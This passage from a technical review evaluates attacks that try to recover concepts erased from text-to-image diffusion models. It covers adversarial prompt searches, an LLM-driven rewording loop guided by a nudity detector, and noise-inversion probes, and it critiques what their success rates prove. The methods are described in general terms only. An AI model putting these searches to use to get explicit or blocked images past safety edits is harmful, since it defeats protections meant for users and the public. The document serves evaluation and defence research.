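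An erasure method may also alter the text encoder, as do AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, and the method in *TEA* (2026). The edited encoder then maps a prompt prepared with the original encoder to a different embedding. If the prompt fails, the concept may be gone, or the prompt may simply no longer produce the embedding it was chosen to produce. A tester with the edited encoder could repeat the search to find out, but an outsider who can only submit prompts could not.

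### Text that a simple filter can flag

The search optimizes for closeness in the embedding space and does not check whether the tokens form a sentence. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell's prompts through a small classifier that detects gibberish, and it flagged 100% of them. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. It averaged 4,736 for Ring-A-Bell's prompts and 505 for the original I2P prompts.

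A service could therefore block most such prompts easily, but this detector would also block many legitimate ones. It flagged 51% of the original I2P prompts, probably because people often write image prompts as lists of keywords. It flagged only 26% of the prompts from BEAP, which uses the same kind of concept vector to suggest words to a language model.

Someone who downloads the weights can submit gibberish freely, so an unnatural prompt that produces a jeep is still evidence that the erasure failed.

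The images from these prompts were also often poor. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests on five erased models, no Ring-A-Bell image both showed explicit content and met their standards for visual quality and for matching the starting prompt. This matters less to a tester who only wants to know whether the concept is still there than to someone who wants a usable picture of a particular scene.

### The same prompts in 2026

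Erasure papers still use Ring-A-Bell as a standard test. *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts and 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, all for explicit content. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts.

A fixed set of prompts is appealing largely because a developer can generate images from it quickly, without computing gradients, and can test every erasure method on the same text. UnlearnDiffAtk, by contrast, needs a slow new search for each model.

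However, scores from different papers are hard to compare. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 93.7% on Ring-A-Bell prompts in a study by Hsu and colleagues, 59.5% in one by Kusumba and colleagues, and 41.8% in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance*. Different detectors, thresholds and selections of prompts probably account for most of this variation. MMA-Diffusion's success rate on the original model also varied, from 55.2% in tests by Kusumba and colleagues to 96.8% in tests by Mansi, Kori and colleagues.

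Papers use the name "Ring-A-Bell" for different kinds of prompts. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* uses prompts of 75 tokens, close to the length that did much worse than 16 tokens against ESD in Hsu and colleagues' comparison. The examples that *TEA* labels as Ring-A-Bell prompts are readable English sentences that describe the concept openly. They look more like the sentences used to compute a concept vector than the output of a token search.

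Kusumba and colleagues' results show how far a fixed set of prompts can differ from a search on the erased model. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced explicit content. SAFREE intervenes during generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

| Model | Ring-A-Bell prompts | MMA-Diffusion prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.5 | 55.2 | 100 |
| ESD | 13.9 | 11.0 | 78.8 |
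| UCE | 10.1 | 37.8 | 87.3 |
| SAFREE | 22.8 | 37.8 | 85.6 |

The columns have different baselines because only 59.5% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts worked on the original model. Even after adjusting for this, ESD's rate was about 23% of the original model's on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with 79% under UnlearnDiffAtk. R.A.C.E., another method trained against adversarial inputs, had a rate of 0% on the Ring-A-Bell prompts and 50.8% under UnlearnDiffAtk.

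A low score shows that particular prompts which worked on the original model no longer work, but it is poor evidence that the model has lost the concept. SAFREE, for example, cut the Ring-A-Bell rate by more than half without removing anything from the weights. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance*, which also leaves the weights unchanged, states that its own tests measure whether the method suppresses the output while it is running, not whether the model has lost the concept. A fixed set is still a useful first check, because it takes little effort to run and a high score is enough to reject an erasure.

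A public prompt set also becomes less useful as developers use it to make design choices. Kusumba and colleagues compared three versions of their training objective partly on the Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion prompts. The version they adopted scored 0.0% and 0.6%, while the weakest scored 6.4% and 14.1%. Their main results used the same two sets and also included UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeded against the chosen version 33.9% of the time. A developer could reduce this problem by settling the design before generating new Ring-A-Bell prompts from new pairs, but the score would not be directly comparable with those in earlier papers.

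## Searching with the erased model's own images as feedback

When a prompt prepared in advance fails, the tester cannot tell whether the model has lost the concept or the prompt used the wrong words. A tester who can keep requesting images can look at the results and try other words. BEAP, a probe that Komaei Koma and colleagues published in May 2026 and revised in October, uses a language model to automate this search.

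### One round of the search

Suppose a developer has erased golf balls from a model, and the starting prompt describes a golf ball on wet grass. Each round has four steps:

1. The language model, by default DeepSeek-V3.1, writes ten rewordings.
2. The erased model draws one image for each.
3. Three programs score every image. A detector looks for the target concept, a model called ImageReward judges how well the image matches the starting prompt, and a third program rates its visual quality.
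4. The search picks three of the prompts and passes them to the language model with their scores, as material for the next ten.

The search stops when one image passes all three thresholds, or after ten rounds and 100 images.

Step 4 picks a prompt at random, with probability proportional to exp(R_i/T), where R_i is the ImageReward score of prompt i and T is a constant. With T = 0.1, a prompt that scores 0.5 is about 7.4 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.3. The randomness helps the search avoid settling too early on one wording. This step does not use the concept detector's score, which affects the next round only as input to the language model.

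BEAP also supplies 20 common English words that lie close to the concept vector, which it computes with a separate text encoder. The final prompts contained only one or two of these words on average. The search did almost as well without them, averaging 94.6% success instead of 97.8%.

### Results on five erased models

The main experiment tested for explicit content, using the 200 I2P prompts most strongly associated with nudity. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasure with UCE, ESD, SPM, Receler and MACE, which adjusts the cross-attention matrices through small added modules. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded. The strict rule also requires the image to pass the thresholds for quality and for matching the starting prompt. The last column gives the average number of images BEAP needed under the ordinary rule, counting each failed search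 as 100.

| Erasure method | Original prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | BEAP | BEAP, strict rule | Images per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6 | 60 | 99 | 28 | 33 |
| ESD | 46 | 61 | 95 | 69 | 42 |
| MACE | 12 | 22 | 97 | 42 | 42 |
| SPM | 46 | 68 | 99 | 72 | 18 |
| Receler | 26 | 70 | 99 | 55 | 27 |
| Average | 27.2 | 56.2 | 97.8 | 53.2 | 32 |

The search needs far more images under the strict rule, about 87 per prompt by the same calculation. That is close to the limit, and the search still fails almost half the time. UCE's low strict score of 28% is probably due more to damaged image quality than to better protection. Before any probing, its images for the original prompts averaged 0.30 on the quality score, well below the passing mark of 0.40.

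A search that sees a detector's scores may find images that trigger the detector without showing the concept. According to the October revision of their paper, Komaei Koma and colleagues therefore guided the search with NudeNet and judged the results with a different detector, OpenNSFW2. In the May version, they named NudeNet as the judge too, yet all 21 success rates that appear in both versions are identical. Two different detectors would be very unlikely to agree to the percentage point that often, so it is unclear whether OpenNSFW2 produced the published figures. If NudeNet did, the 97.8% is probably somewhat too high.

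The attack may also succeed less often than reported on an unfamiliar model, because the attacker would not know the best settings in advance. Komaei Koma and colleagues varied the length of the word list and the number of rewordings per round, and the values they adopted did best overall on the same erased models. Suggesting 10 words instead of 20 lowered success on ESD from 95% to 72%, and suggesting 30 lowered success on MACE from 97% to 84%.

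### How a probe with less access can win

BEAP can beat UnlearnDiffAtk despite having less access because the two searches differ in other ways as well.

UnlearnDiffAtk only adds a few tokens to a prompt, so any wording that the edit suppresses stays in place, whereas BEAP can replace all of it. Adding slightly more tokens would not have closed the gap between the two methods, because UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on ESD stayed between 71% and 76% when Zhang and colleagues varied the number of tokens.

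UnlearnDiffAtk tries to minimize the noise-prediction error on one chosen picture, although the detector would accept many others. BEAP has no gradient to follow, but it uses the finished images' scores, which are closer to what the test measures.

Finally, BEAP can draw up to 100 images for each prompt and needs only one to succeed. Komaei Koma and colleagues do not report how many images UnlearnDiffAtk drew, and they say UnlearnDiffAtk's optimisation steps are not directly comparable with BEAP's rounds. The strict rule also favours BEAP, which searches for images that match the prompt and look good, while UnlearnDiffAtk's loss does not measure visual quality. UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 18.8% under that rule.

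The comparison therefore does not measure how much access to the weights helps a tester. A better experiment would start UnlearnDiffAtk from BEAP's rewordings and allow both probes the same number of images.

### What repeated tries could achieve alone

The original Stable Diffusion 1.4, with nothing erased, produced explicit images for only 50% of the 200 prompts. BEAP succeeded much more often on every erased model, so its score doesn't measure how much of the lost ability came back. The original model had one try per prompt, whereas BEAP had up to 100 and could make the wording more suggestive each time. Under the strict rule, the original model scored 17%, lower than BEAP's score on any erased model. Komaei Koma and colleagues did not run the search on the original model, which would have given a fairer baseline.

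Extra tries can raise a success rate a great deal without any feedback. If each image has a chance p of showing the concept, and the images are independent, the chance that at least one of n images shows it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The UCE model produced explicit images for 6% of the original prompts. If each image has a 6% chance of being explicit, the chance of getting at least one in 32 independent tries, about BEAP's average, is 1 − 0.94³² ≈ 86%. Over the full 100 tries, it is 99.8%. For MACE, which started at 12%, the chance is 98% after 32 tries. The other three models started at 26% or more, so they would be almost certain to produce one. On these assumptions, repetition alone could account for nearly all of the headline result.

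These assumptions are too simple, however. The 6% rate is an average across 200 prompts, and the chance may vary from prompt to prompt. In the extreme case, 12 of the prompts would always work and the other 188 never would, so repeating them would leave the rate at 6%. BEAP's tries are also related, because each round builds on the last and all the rewordings of a prompt start from the same random noise. But a rewording may have a much better chance than the original prompt, so repeated tries could do better than the formula predicts.

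Two results suggest that real tries are far from independent. When BEAP wrote only five rewordings per round, it succeeded on 63% of prompts for the UCE model, whereas 50 independent tries with a 6% chance each would give 95%. It also succeeded less often with 15 rewordings per round than with ten (77% against 95%), even though more independent tries would have raised the success rate. Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute this drop to redundant rewordings.

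The other result comes from the random-text test by Zhang and colleagues, in which 40 tries per prompt defeated ESD only 57.8% of the time. In a separate test, they changed only the starting noise, and an average of 14.0% of the images succeeded. If each try had an independent 14.0% chance of success, at least one of 40 would succeed 99.8% of the time. The random-text result is well below that, although random words may also weaken a prompt.

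Neither test compares BEAP with the control it needs, the same number of images from plain rewordings. For this control, the language model would write up to 100 rewordings of each prompt without seeing any scores, and the erased model would generate an image from each with the same starting noise. Any advantage BEAP still had over the control would come from the feedback. A second set, with new starting noise for each image, would show how much BEAP loses by keeping the noise fixed.

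The outcome would matter less for judging the erased models, since they produced the images either way. If plain rewordings worked nearly as well, that would be worse for a developer, because ordinary users could then recover the concept accidentally.

### Plain descriptions of everyday objects

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) provides some evidence of what rewording can do without feedback. It tested erasure on 79 everyday objects. For each one, ChatGPT wrote five long descriptions that didn't name the object, and the erased models generated 30 images from each description, with no prompt search. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier detected the object.

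| Model | Object's name | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.3 | 76.8 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 38.3 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 29.5 |

MACE seems to erase an object almost perfectly when the prompt names it, but a long description brings the object back in nearly a third of images. Ten independent tries would produce the object at least once about 13% of the time with the name and about 97% of the time with a description. These rates are averages over very different objects, some of which may never come back, so the 97% is again only an illustration. Still, most of the gain here comes from changing the words once, which requires no feedback.

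Descriptions are much less useful for faces. Long descriptions of 50 celebrities produced the right person in only 7.5% of images from the original model and 0.3% after erasure with UCE. For painting styles, descriptions produced the right style in 10.9% of images from the original model and 4.5% from the ESD model. BEAP's published results cover only explicit content and one object, so they provide little evidence about whether it could recover a particular person.

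### Recovering a golf ball

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested only one object, a golf ball. They had GPT-5.1 write 50 prompts containing the phrase "golf ball" and tried them on a UCE model and a Receler model. They used one image classifier, based on DINOv2, to guide the search and another, ResNet-50, to judge the results.

UCE had failed before the search began, since its erased model still drew a golf ball for 88% of the original prompts. The rise to 100% with BEAP is therefore almost no evidence about the probe. Receler satisfied the weak claim, with a rate of 0%. Ring-A-Bell raised that to 8% and BEAP to 92%, or 66% under the strict rule. BEAP needed about 54 images per prompt, including all the images generated in failed searches.

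This experiment shows recovery more clearly than the other. The original model drew a golf ball for 98% of the prompts, so the edit had an effect, and the search almost entirely reversed it using readable text. Repeated tries with the original prompts are unlikely to explain the recovery, since none of the prompts worked at first.

Plain rewordings are a more serious alternative explanation. A rewording that works only 2.5% of the time would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent images. Given how much the descriptions in EMMA helped against MACE, a rewording could easily work that often. The experiment shows that ordinary language can bring back the golf ball, but not that the tester needed image scores to find the right words.

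### Feedback from inside the model

Two other probes, ReLAPSe and ZIUM, also adapt to the erased model but need more than its finished images.

| Probe | What it adjusts | Feedback from the erased model | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAP | The whole prompt | Finished images | Image requests only |
| ReLAPSe | A language model that writes whole prompts | Noise-prediction errors and finished images | Internal predictions, but no gradients through the erased model |
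| UnlearnDiffAtk | A few added tokens | Gradients of the noise-prediction error | Full weights |
| ZIUM | A module that turns pictures into embeddings | Gradients of the noise-prediction error | Full weights |

Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026), in *ReLAPSe*, train a language model to write prompts that help the erased model recognise a picture of the target. The tester adds noise to the picture and measures how much better the erased model predicts that noise with the prompt y than with an empty prompt:

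R(y) = average of [‖ε − ε_θ̂(z_t, ∅, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ̂(z_t, c(y), t)‖²]

Here c(y) is the encoded prompt and θ̂ stands for the erased model's weights, as before. A positive reward means that the prompt helped.

The language model writes eight prompts at a time, and training rescales each prompt's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a group of four, for example, rewards of 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and −0.01 would become about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first prompt more likely and the last less likely. This rescaling lets even tiny differences in reward guide the training. BEAP instead keeps its language model's weights fixed and only gives it the scores as input.

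When no image yet shows the target, this reward probably gives the search more information than a detector does, because one prompt can still lower the error slightly more than another. But image services typically don't let users submit a noisy latent and see the predicted noise. In practice, the tester needs a private copy of the erased model, so ReLAPSe does not show what an outsider who can only submit prompts could do.

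ReLAPSe has two versions. One trains separately for each picture, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops early if a prompt produces the target. The other trains one language model on all the pictures for a concept. This takes longer at the start, but the model can then write new prompts without another search.

ZIUM (Yook, Jhun and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a picture. A captioning module converts the picture into vectors, which the tester feeds to the erased model's text encoder together with any extra text, such as a description of the background. The input is therefore an embedding, not text. The tester trains the module for 100 iterations, using gradients through the erased model to minimise that model's noise-prediction error. Kolton and colleagues nonetheless group ZIUM with methods that lack direct feedback from the erased model.

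The next table gives success rates on ESD models. The UnlearnDiffAtk figures are those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Target concept | Original prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReLAPSe, one picture | ReLAPSe, shared | ZIUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14 | 60 | 96 | 84 | 62 |
| Parachute | 4 | 54 | 98 | 94 | 76 |
| Tench | 2 | 36 | 64 | 38 | Not tested |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 24 | 82 | 50 | Not tested |
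| Van Gogh's style | 2 | 32 | 44 | 34 | 86 |

ReLAPSe did better on churches and parachutes, and ZIUM did much better on Van Gogh's style. This fits the earlier evidence that text recovers a style poorly and that learned vectors work better. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using learned vectors, because ZIUM's vectors come from a picture in that style and may already contain some of it.

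Extra tries also make ReLAPSe's lead hard to interpret. Kolton and colleagues sample several prompts for each test case and count a success if any one works, but they do not report how many. They also took their comparison figures from earlier papers instead of running every probe under the same rule. One of the rewritten parachute prompts they publish is just a fuller description of the scene that still contains the word "parachute". A control with the same number of untrained rewordings would therefore be as useful here as for BEAP.

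Across 19 combinations of concept and erased model, ZIUM averaged an 87.8% success rate, compared with 65.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk in the same study. Yook and colleagues call the method "zero-shot" because a tester who has trained the module on an erased model can reuse it on that model with new pictures of the same concept. Reuse cut the time per attack on ESD from 9 minutes to 0.2, but lowered success from 86% to 50% for Van Gogh's style and from 76% to 48% for parachutes. They leave a version that transfers between models to future work.

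## Probes through images and noise, and what a recovered image proves

ZIUM builds its input from a picture of the target, so the images it recovers may come as much from that picture as from the erased model. The same doubt applies to probes that use images or noise instead of wording. A tester can give the erased model a half-finished picture, a picture with part of it missing, or starting noise computed from a picture, and check whether the target appears.

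Erasure mostly changes how a model responds to text, so testers have good reason to probe it with images and noise as well. If a model with the tench erased still draws the fish when no prompt mentions it, the ability to draw it may have survived. But an input made from a picture of a tench may already contain most of the fish.

| Probe | What the tester submits | What the tester needs from the erased model |
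|---|---|---|
| Noise inverted on the original model | Starting noise computed from a picture | A way to submit starting noise |
| Noise inverted on the erased model | Starting noise computed from a picture | A private copy, to read its noise predictions |
| TINA and TINA+ | Starting noise optimised to reproduce a picture | Full weights, to compute gradients |
| Completion | A picture that the original model has begun to draw | A way to submit a partly denoised latent |
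| Inpainting | A picture with one region masked | An image-editing feature |
| Added noise | The concept's name | Control of the sampler |
| Classifier guidance | Corrections from a separate classifier at each step | Control of the sampler |

Only TINA and TINA+ compute gradients through the erased model, but most of the other probes still need more control than a prompt box provides. Inpainting is the exception, since ordinary image editors often include it.

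### Starting noise computed from a picture

A sampler that adds no randomness always turns the same starting noise into the same image. Inversion runs this process backwards. The tester encodes a picture as a latent and, at each step, puts back the noise that the model would have removed. The result is starting noise that should produce the same picture.

In M-ErasureBench, Weng and colleagues tested inverted noise alongside text prompts and learned embeddings, with and without access to the erased model. For each of ten classes, they generated 150 reference pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from five short prompts and 30 random seeds. Ring-A-Bell prompts raised the rate at which erased concepts reappeared from 26.5% to 66.7% for ESD and from 18.5% to 36.9% for UCE. The rate for Receler stayed at about 15% with these prompts, but inverted noise worked far better against it.

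The next table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the target when the original model's noise was submitted with different words.

| Erasure method | No prompt | "image" | "object" | Concept's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 57.3 | 40.7 | 53.1 | 39.5 |
| UCE | 95.2 | 58.9 | 36.9 | 34.7 |
| Receler | 79.0 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 28.0 |

Naming the concept gave the lowest rate for all three methods, presumably because the name triggers the edit. Each of these rates was still higher than the rate when the name was used with ordinary random noise.

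UCE's 95.2% fits the earlier point that its edit has little effect when the prompt is empty. The erased model then behaves almost like the original, so the original's noise leads back to almost the original picture. This is good evidence that UCE leaves the ability in place, but the evidence comes mainly from how little the edit changes. If the model behaves almost identically without a prompt, it must have kept nearly everything it could draw without one.

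A tester may not need the exact original model. When Weng and colleagues computed the noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, the rate rose to 89.9% for ESD and 90.5% for Receler. They suggest that noise from a mismatched model falls outside the region where the erased model learned to suppress the concept. They write that the rate rose for every method, but UCE's fell from 95.2% to 78.1%.

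### Making the inversion exact

Ordinary inversion is only approximate. If A_t and B_t are numbers fixed by the noise schedule, the exact relation between neighbouring steps, with an empty prompt, is

z_t = A_t z_{t−1} + B_t ε_θ̂(z_t, ∅, t)

The unknown z_t appears on both sides of the equation, so the tester would need the prediction at z_t to calculate z_t. Ordinary inversion uses the prediction at z_{t−1} instead, and the errors build up over many steps.

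Suppose the latent is a single number, with z_{t−1} = 1, A_t = 1 and B_t = 0.4, and the network always predicts half of its input. Ordinary inversion gives 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. Running the sampler forwards from 1.2 gives 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.96 instead of 1. The exact answer is 1.25, and the sampler returns to 1 from there.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, look for this exact answer by minimising

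‖A_t z_{t−1} + B_t ε_θ̂(z_t, ∅, t) − z_t‖²

TINA adjusts z_t with 25 gradient updates at each of 50 steps, then runs the erased model from the resulting noise with an empty prompt. The gradients pass through the erased model, so TINA is a white-box probe. The target pictures came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

TINA did well against erasure methods on which text-based probes had failed. It recovered the tench from 72% of pictures on STEREO, which searches for adversarial inputs and trains the model against them, and from 78% on Scissorhands, which targets the weights most sensitive to the data it should forget. The rates for Concept Inversion were 2% and 0%. Xiang and colleagues called successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists.

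### The same result from an untrained network

An exact inversion does not require the network to have learned anything about the picture, because any starting noise that leads back to the picture satisfies the equation. In the one-number example, if the network instead predicts minus half of its input, the exact solution is about 0.83, and the sampler still returns from 0.83 to 1.

The team found this problem in its own method. A longer paper, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), repeats the test on a U-Net with random weights, which has learned nothing. The table gives success rates for Van Gogh's style. RECE extends UCE by repeatedly finding and removing embeddings that still bring the concept back.

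| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32 | 8 | 70 | 60 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 56 | 18 | 72 | 70 |
| Concept Ablation | 77 | 14 | 74 | 72 |
| MACE | 56 | 26 | 72 | 72 |
| SPM | 88 | 36 | 80 | 74 |
| RECE | 64 | 40 | 74 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 44 | 70 | 68 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
| Untrained network | Not tested | Not tested | 60 | 0 |

TINA "recovered" Van Gogh's style from the untrained network 60% of the time, more often than from STEREO. For Taylor Swift's face, the rate from the untrained network was 88%.

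Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence. A successful probe multiplies the odds that the concept survived by

P(success | concept survived) / P(success | concept gone)

If ESD's 70% is the numerator and the untrained network's 60% is the denominator, the ratio is about 1.17. One successful reconstruction would then raise a 50% belief that the style had survived to about 54%. For STEREO, the same calculation would slightly favour the view that the style was gone. An untrained network is a crude stand-in for a model that has lost one concept, but the comparison still suggests that TINA's results cannot be definitive proof.

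TINA+ tries to exclude these false recoveries by checking the size of the latent at each step. In the one-number example, the second network's latent shrank from 1 to 0.83. In Stable Diffusion, the squared length of a latent should normally grow as the picture turns into noise. If ᾱ_t is the share of the picture's squared length that remains at step t, and D is the number of values in the latent, the expected squared length is

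m_t = ᾱ_t ‖z_0‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) D

TINA+ adds a penalty when the latent's squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below its expected value, m_t. Near the end of the inversion, this threshold is about 11% below m_t for a latent of 16,384 numbers. TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the inversion and instead mixes the picture directly with random noise, because the earliest steps are numerically fragile.

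With both changes, the untrained network's score fell to 0% for Van Gogh and for Taylor Swift, while the erased models' scores changed little. Both changes mattered, since mixing in noise alone left the untrained network at 28% for Van Gogh and 60% for Swift. Across eight erasure methods, TINA+ averaged 89.5% for churches, 88.5% for parachutes, 79.3% for garbage trucks and 75.0% for tenches. It also recovered parachutes from 42 of 50 pictures on an ESD-edited version of PixArt, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. Prompts that named parachutes had recovered none on that model.

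However, an untrained network is a weak control because it cannot remove noise from any picture. A model trained on millions of photographs, none of them of a tench, would keep its latents at roughly the right size, so the penalty would rarely affect it. The check also doesn't measure what the picture shows. Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty after seeing how untrained networks fail, so its success on an untrained network is weaker evidence than success on a new kind of control would be.

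The scores are ambiguous. On seven models with churches erased, TINA+ scored between 90% and 94%, while UnlearnDiffAtk ranged from 4% to 98%. TINA+'s consistently high scores could mean that all seven edits left the same visual ability untouched, or that the starting noise contained the church and any competent model could decode it.

Xiang and colleagues also cite the network's internal activity as evidence. They optimised starting noise for four erased objects and fed it to ESD models. The activations formed a separate cluster for each object, although the noise itself did not. But each object's noise went through a different model, the one from which that object had been erased, so the clusters could reflect differences between the four models. Feeding all the noise through one model would remove this problem.

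In an earlier paper, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025), Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues examined how likely the recovered noise was as a random starting point. They inverted pictures of six erased concepts on models edited with nine methods, and found noise that had high likelihood and reproduced the pictures closely. This is harder to achieve than reconstructing a picture from an arbitrary latent. They also found several distinct starting points for the same picture. But high likelihood is good evidence of memory only if the noise recovered from pictures of things the model never learned is less likely. Multiple starting points could mean either that the concept remains in many parts of the latent space or that almost any picture has starting points there.

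### Revealing a concept or supplying it

A probe reveals a concept if it draws on information about it that remains in the erased model's weights. It supplies the concept if its input contains enough information for a capable model to produce the image without having learned the concept. When a model produces an image of a tench after that concept has been erased, people usually infer that its weights still encode the concept, which assumes that the input did not supply it.

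This assumption gets weaker as the input gets larger. The table below gives an upper limit on how much information different inputs to Stable Diffusion 1.4 can hold, assuming a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens and 16 bits per number.

| Input | Contents | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk's additions for objects and styles | 3 tokens | 47 |
| A short Ring-A-Bell prompt | 16 tokens | 250 |
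| A RECORD prompt | 64 tokens | 1,000 |
| A learned embedding | 768 numbers | 12,000 |
| Starting noise | 16,384 numbers | 262,000 |
| A whole encoded prompt | 59,136 numbers | 946,000 |

The network may ignore most of this capacity, so the table does not show how much information about a tench an input carries. But starting noise contains as many numbers as the encoded picture, so it could encode every detail. Three tokens can describe a particular fish only if the model already associates them with something like it.

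Results on the more robust edits are consistent with larger inputs supplying the concept. With inputs taken from the original model, embeddings recovered everyday objects from Receler 12.4% of the time, while noise recovered them 79.0% of the time. On STEREO, Concept Inversion recovered the tench 2% of the time, while TINA+ recovered it 66% of the time.

But the noise probes also use an empty prompt, which avoids the text that the edit was trained to resist, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the noise. Adding the concept's name to the same noise cut Receler's rate from 79.0% to 28.0%, which suggests that much of the probes' success comes from avoiding text. Perhaps Receler leaves the model able to generate the objects and only blocks text prompts for them.

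Weng and colleagues' defence, IRECE, also helps show where the information lies. Early in generation, it finds the part of the latent that responds to the concept's name and replaces it with fresh noise, without changing the weights. With the original model's noise and no prompt, this lowered the rate from 95.2% to 54.7% for UCE and from 79.0% to 37.9% for Receler. Much of what produced the object was therefore in that part of the latent. But even an unedited model would be unlikely to draw another dog in a patch of fresh noise without a prompt for one, so running IRECE on the original model would provide a useful baseline.

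A simple test can help show whether the probe itself supplies the content of a recovered image. A tester could invert a photograph of something the original model could not have learned, such as a product designed after 2022, and see how well the erased model reproduces it. Image editing already depends on models reproducing unfamiliar subjects to some extent, since people upload pictures of their own dogs and living rooms. If the erased model reproduces an unfamiliar product about as often as it reproduces a tench, then reproducing the tench is weak evidence that the model retained the concept.

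### Half-finished pictures, masks and added noise

Lu and colleagues compared several probes on the same erased models, so their results can show how outcomes change with the information supplied. They wanted to tell whether an edit interferes with guidance or makes the model less likely to produce the concept without a prompt (the concept's unconditional likelihood). They tested ten objects and three painting styles.

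Besides those already described, the erasure methods tested included gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on pictures of the target, and Task Vector. Task Vector first fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the target more readily, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction. The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier recognised, as reported in the preprint. In the completion test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest.

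| Erasure method | Concept's name | Learned embedding | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Inpainting | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
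| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The inpainting column is the least informative. The erased models scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, compared with 77.7% for the original. The classifier saw the whole image, including the part the tester had left visible, and it can recognise a church from its tower even if the model fills the middle with something else. Scoring the same pictures with a plain grey patch in the hole would show how much of the result came from the visible part.

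Lu and colleagues also scored the filled region alone with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. These scores separate the methods better than the classifier does. The visible surroundings still help, though, since a model with no information about a particular church may be able to continue its walls.

Having the erased model complete a half-finished picture gives better evidence. After ten steps, UCE's model turned the picture into the target 62.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% for gradient ascent and 6.1% for Task Vector. If the half-finished picture had supplied the whole concept, the gradient ascent and Task Vector models should have completed it more often. General damage cannot easily explain the difference, because the gradient ascent model still drew unrelated concepts correctly 52.2% of the time.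 UCE's model therefore probably supplied some of the concept itself.

Even so, gradient ascent is a biased control because it trains the model to make bad predictions on pictures of the target, so the model may actively spoil a half-drawn church. A model that had never seen churches might finish it better, because the roofline and windows are already there. Completion therefore suggests that UCE kept some of the concept, but doesn't show how much.

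The added-noise probe gives the model the least information about the erased concept. The tester prompts with the concept's name and adds extra random noise after each denoising step, which may move the image off the denoising path set by the edit. Random noise contains no information about churches. Lu and colleagues tried seven noise levels and kept the image that best matched the concept's name according to CLIP, so the extra tries raise the recovery rates. But picking one image out of seven adds less than three bits of information, far too little to describe a church.

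For that reason, ESD-u's rise from 1.0% to 27.7% is better evidence that the concept survived erasure than a much higher score from inverted noise. An ordinary sampler that adds some randomness at each step produced the target in 13.0% of images for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE, so a user could occasionally recover these concepts just by changing a sampler setting.

The conference version adds classifier guidance. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate how likely it was that a noisy latent contained the target, then nudged the latent at each step in the direction that raised this estimate. The method doesn't need gradients through the erased model. They report that it exposed traces of concepts in models that had resisted other probes. But the classifier has learned what the target looks like, and its guidance adds some of that information at every step. Strong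 enough guidance might therefore produce a recognisable image of the target from a model that never had the concept.

Lu and colleagues also tracked what the model drew when given the concept's name as they strengthened the edit. With Gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved steadily away from the original concept and tended to settle on one replacement. With the ESD models, the images changed sharply at first, then showed varied alternatives. Lu and colleagues read the steady pattern as a sign of lowered likelihood and the varied one as a sign of interference with guidance, but they accept that interference can sometimes produce a consistent replacement too.

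They conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is good for ESD and UCE, which failed several probes, including one that supplied almost no information. The evidence that gradient ascent removes a concept is weaker. The model it produced resisted nearly every probe but had also become worse at generating images in general, and resisting a limited set of probes does not establish that the concept's unconditional likelihood is low.

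### Concepts the model never learned

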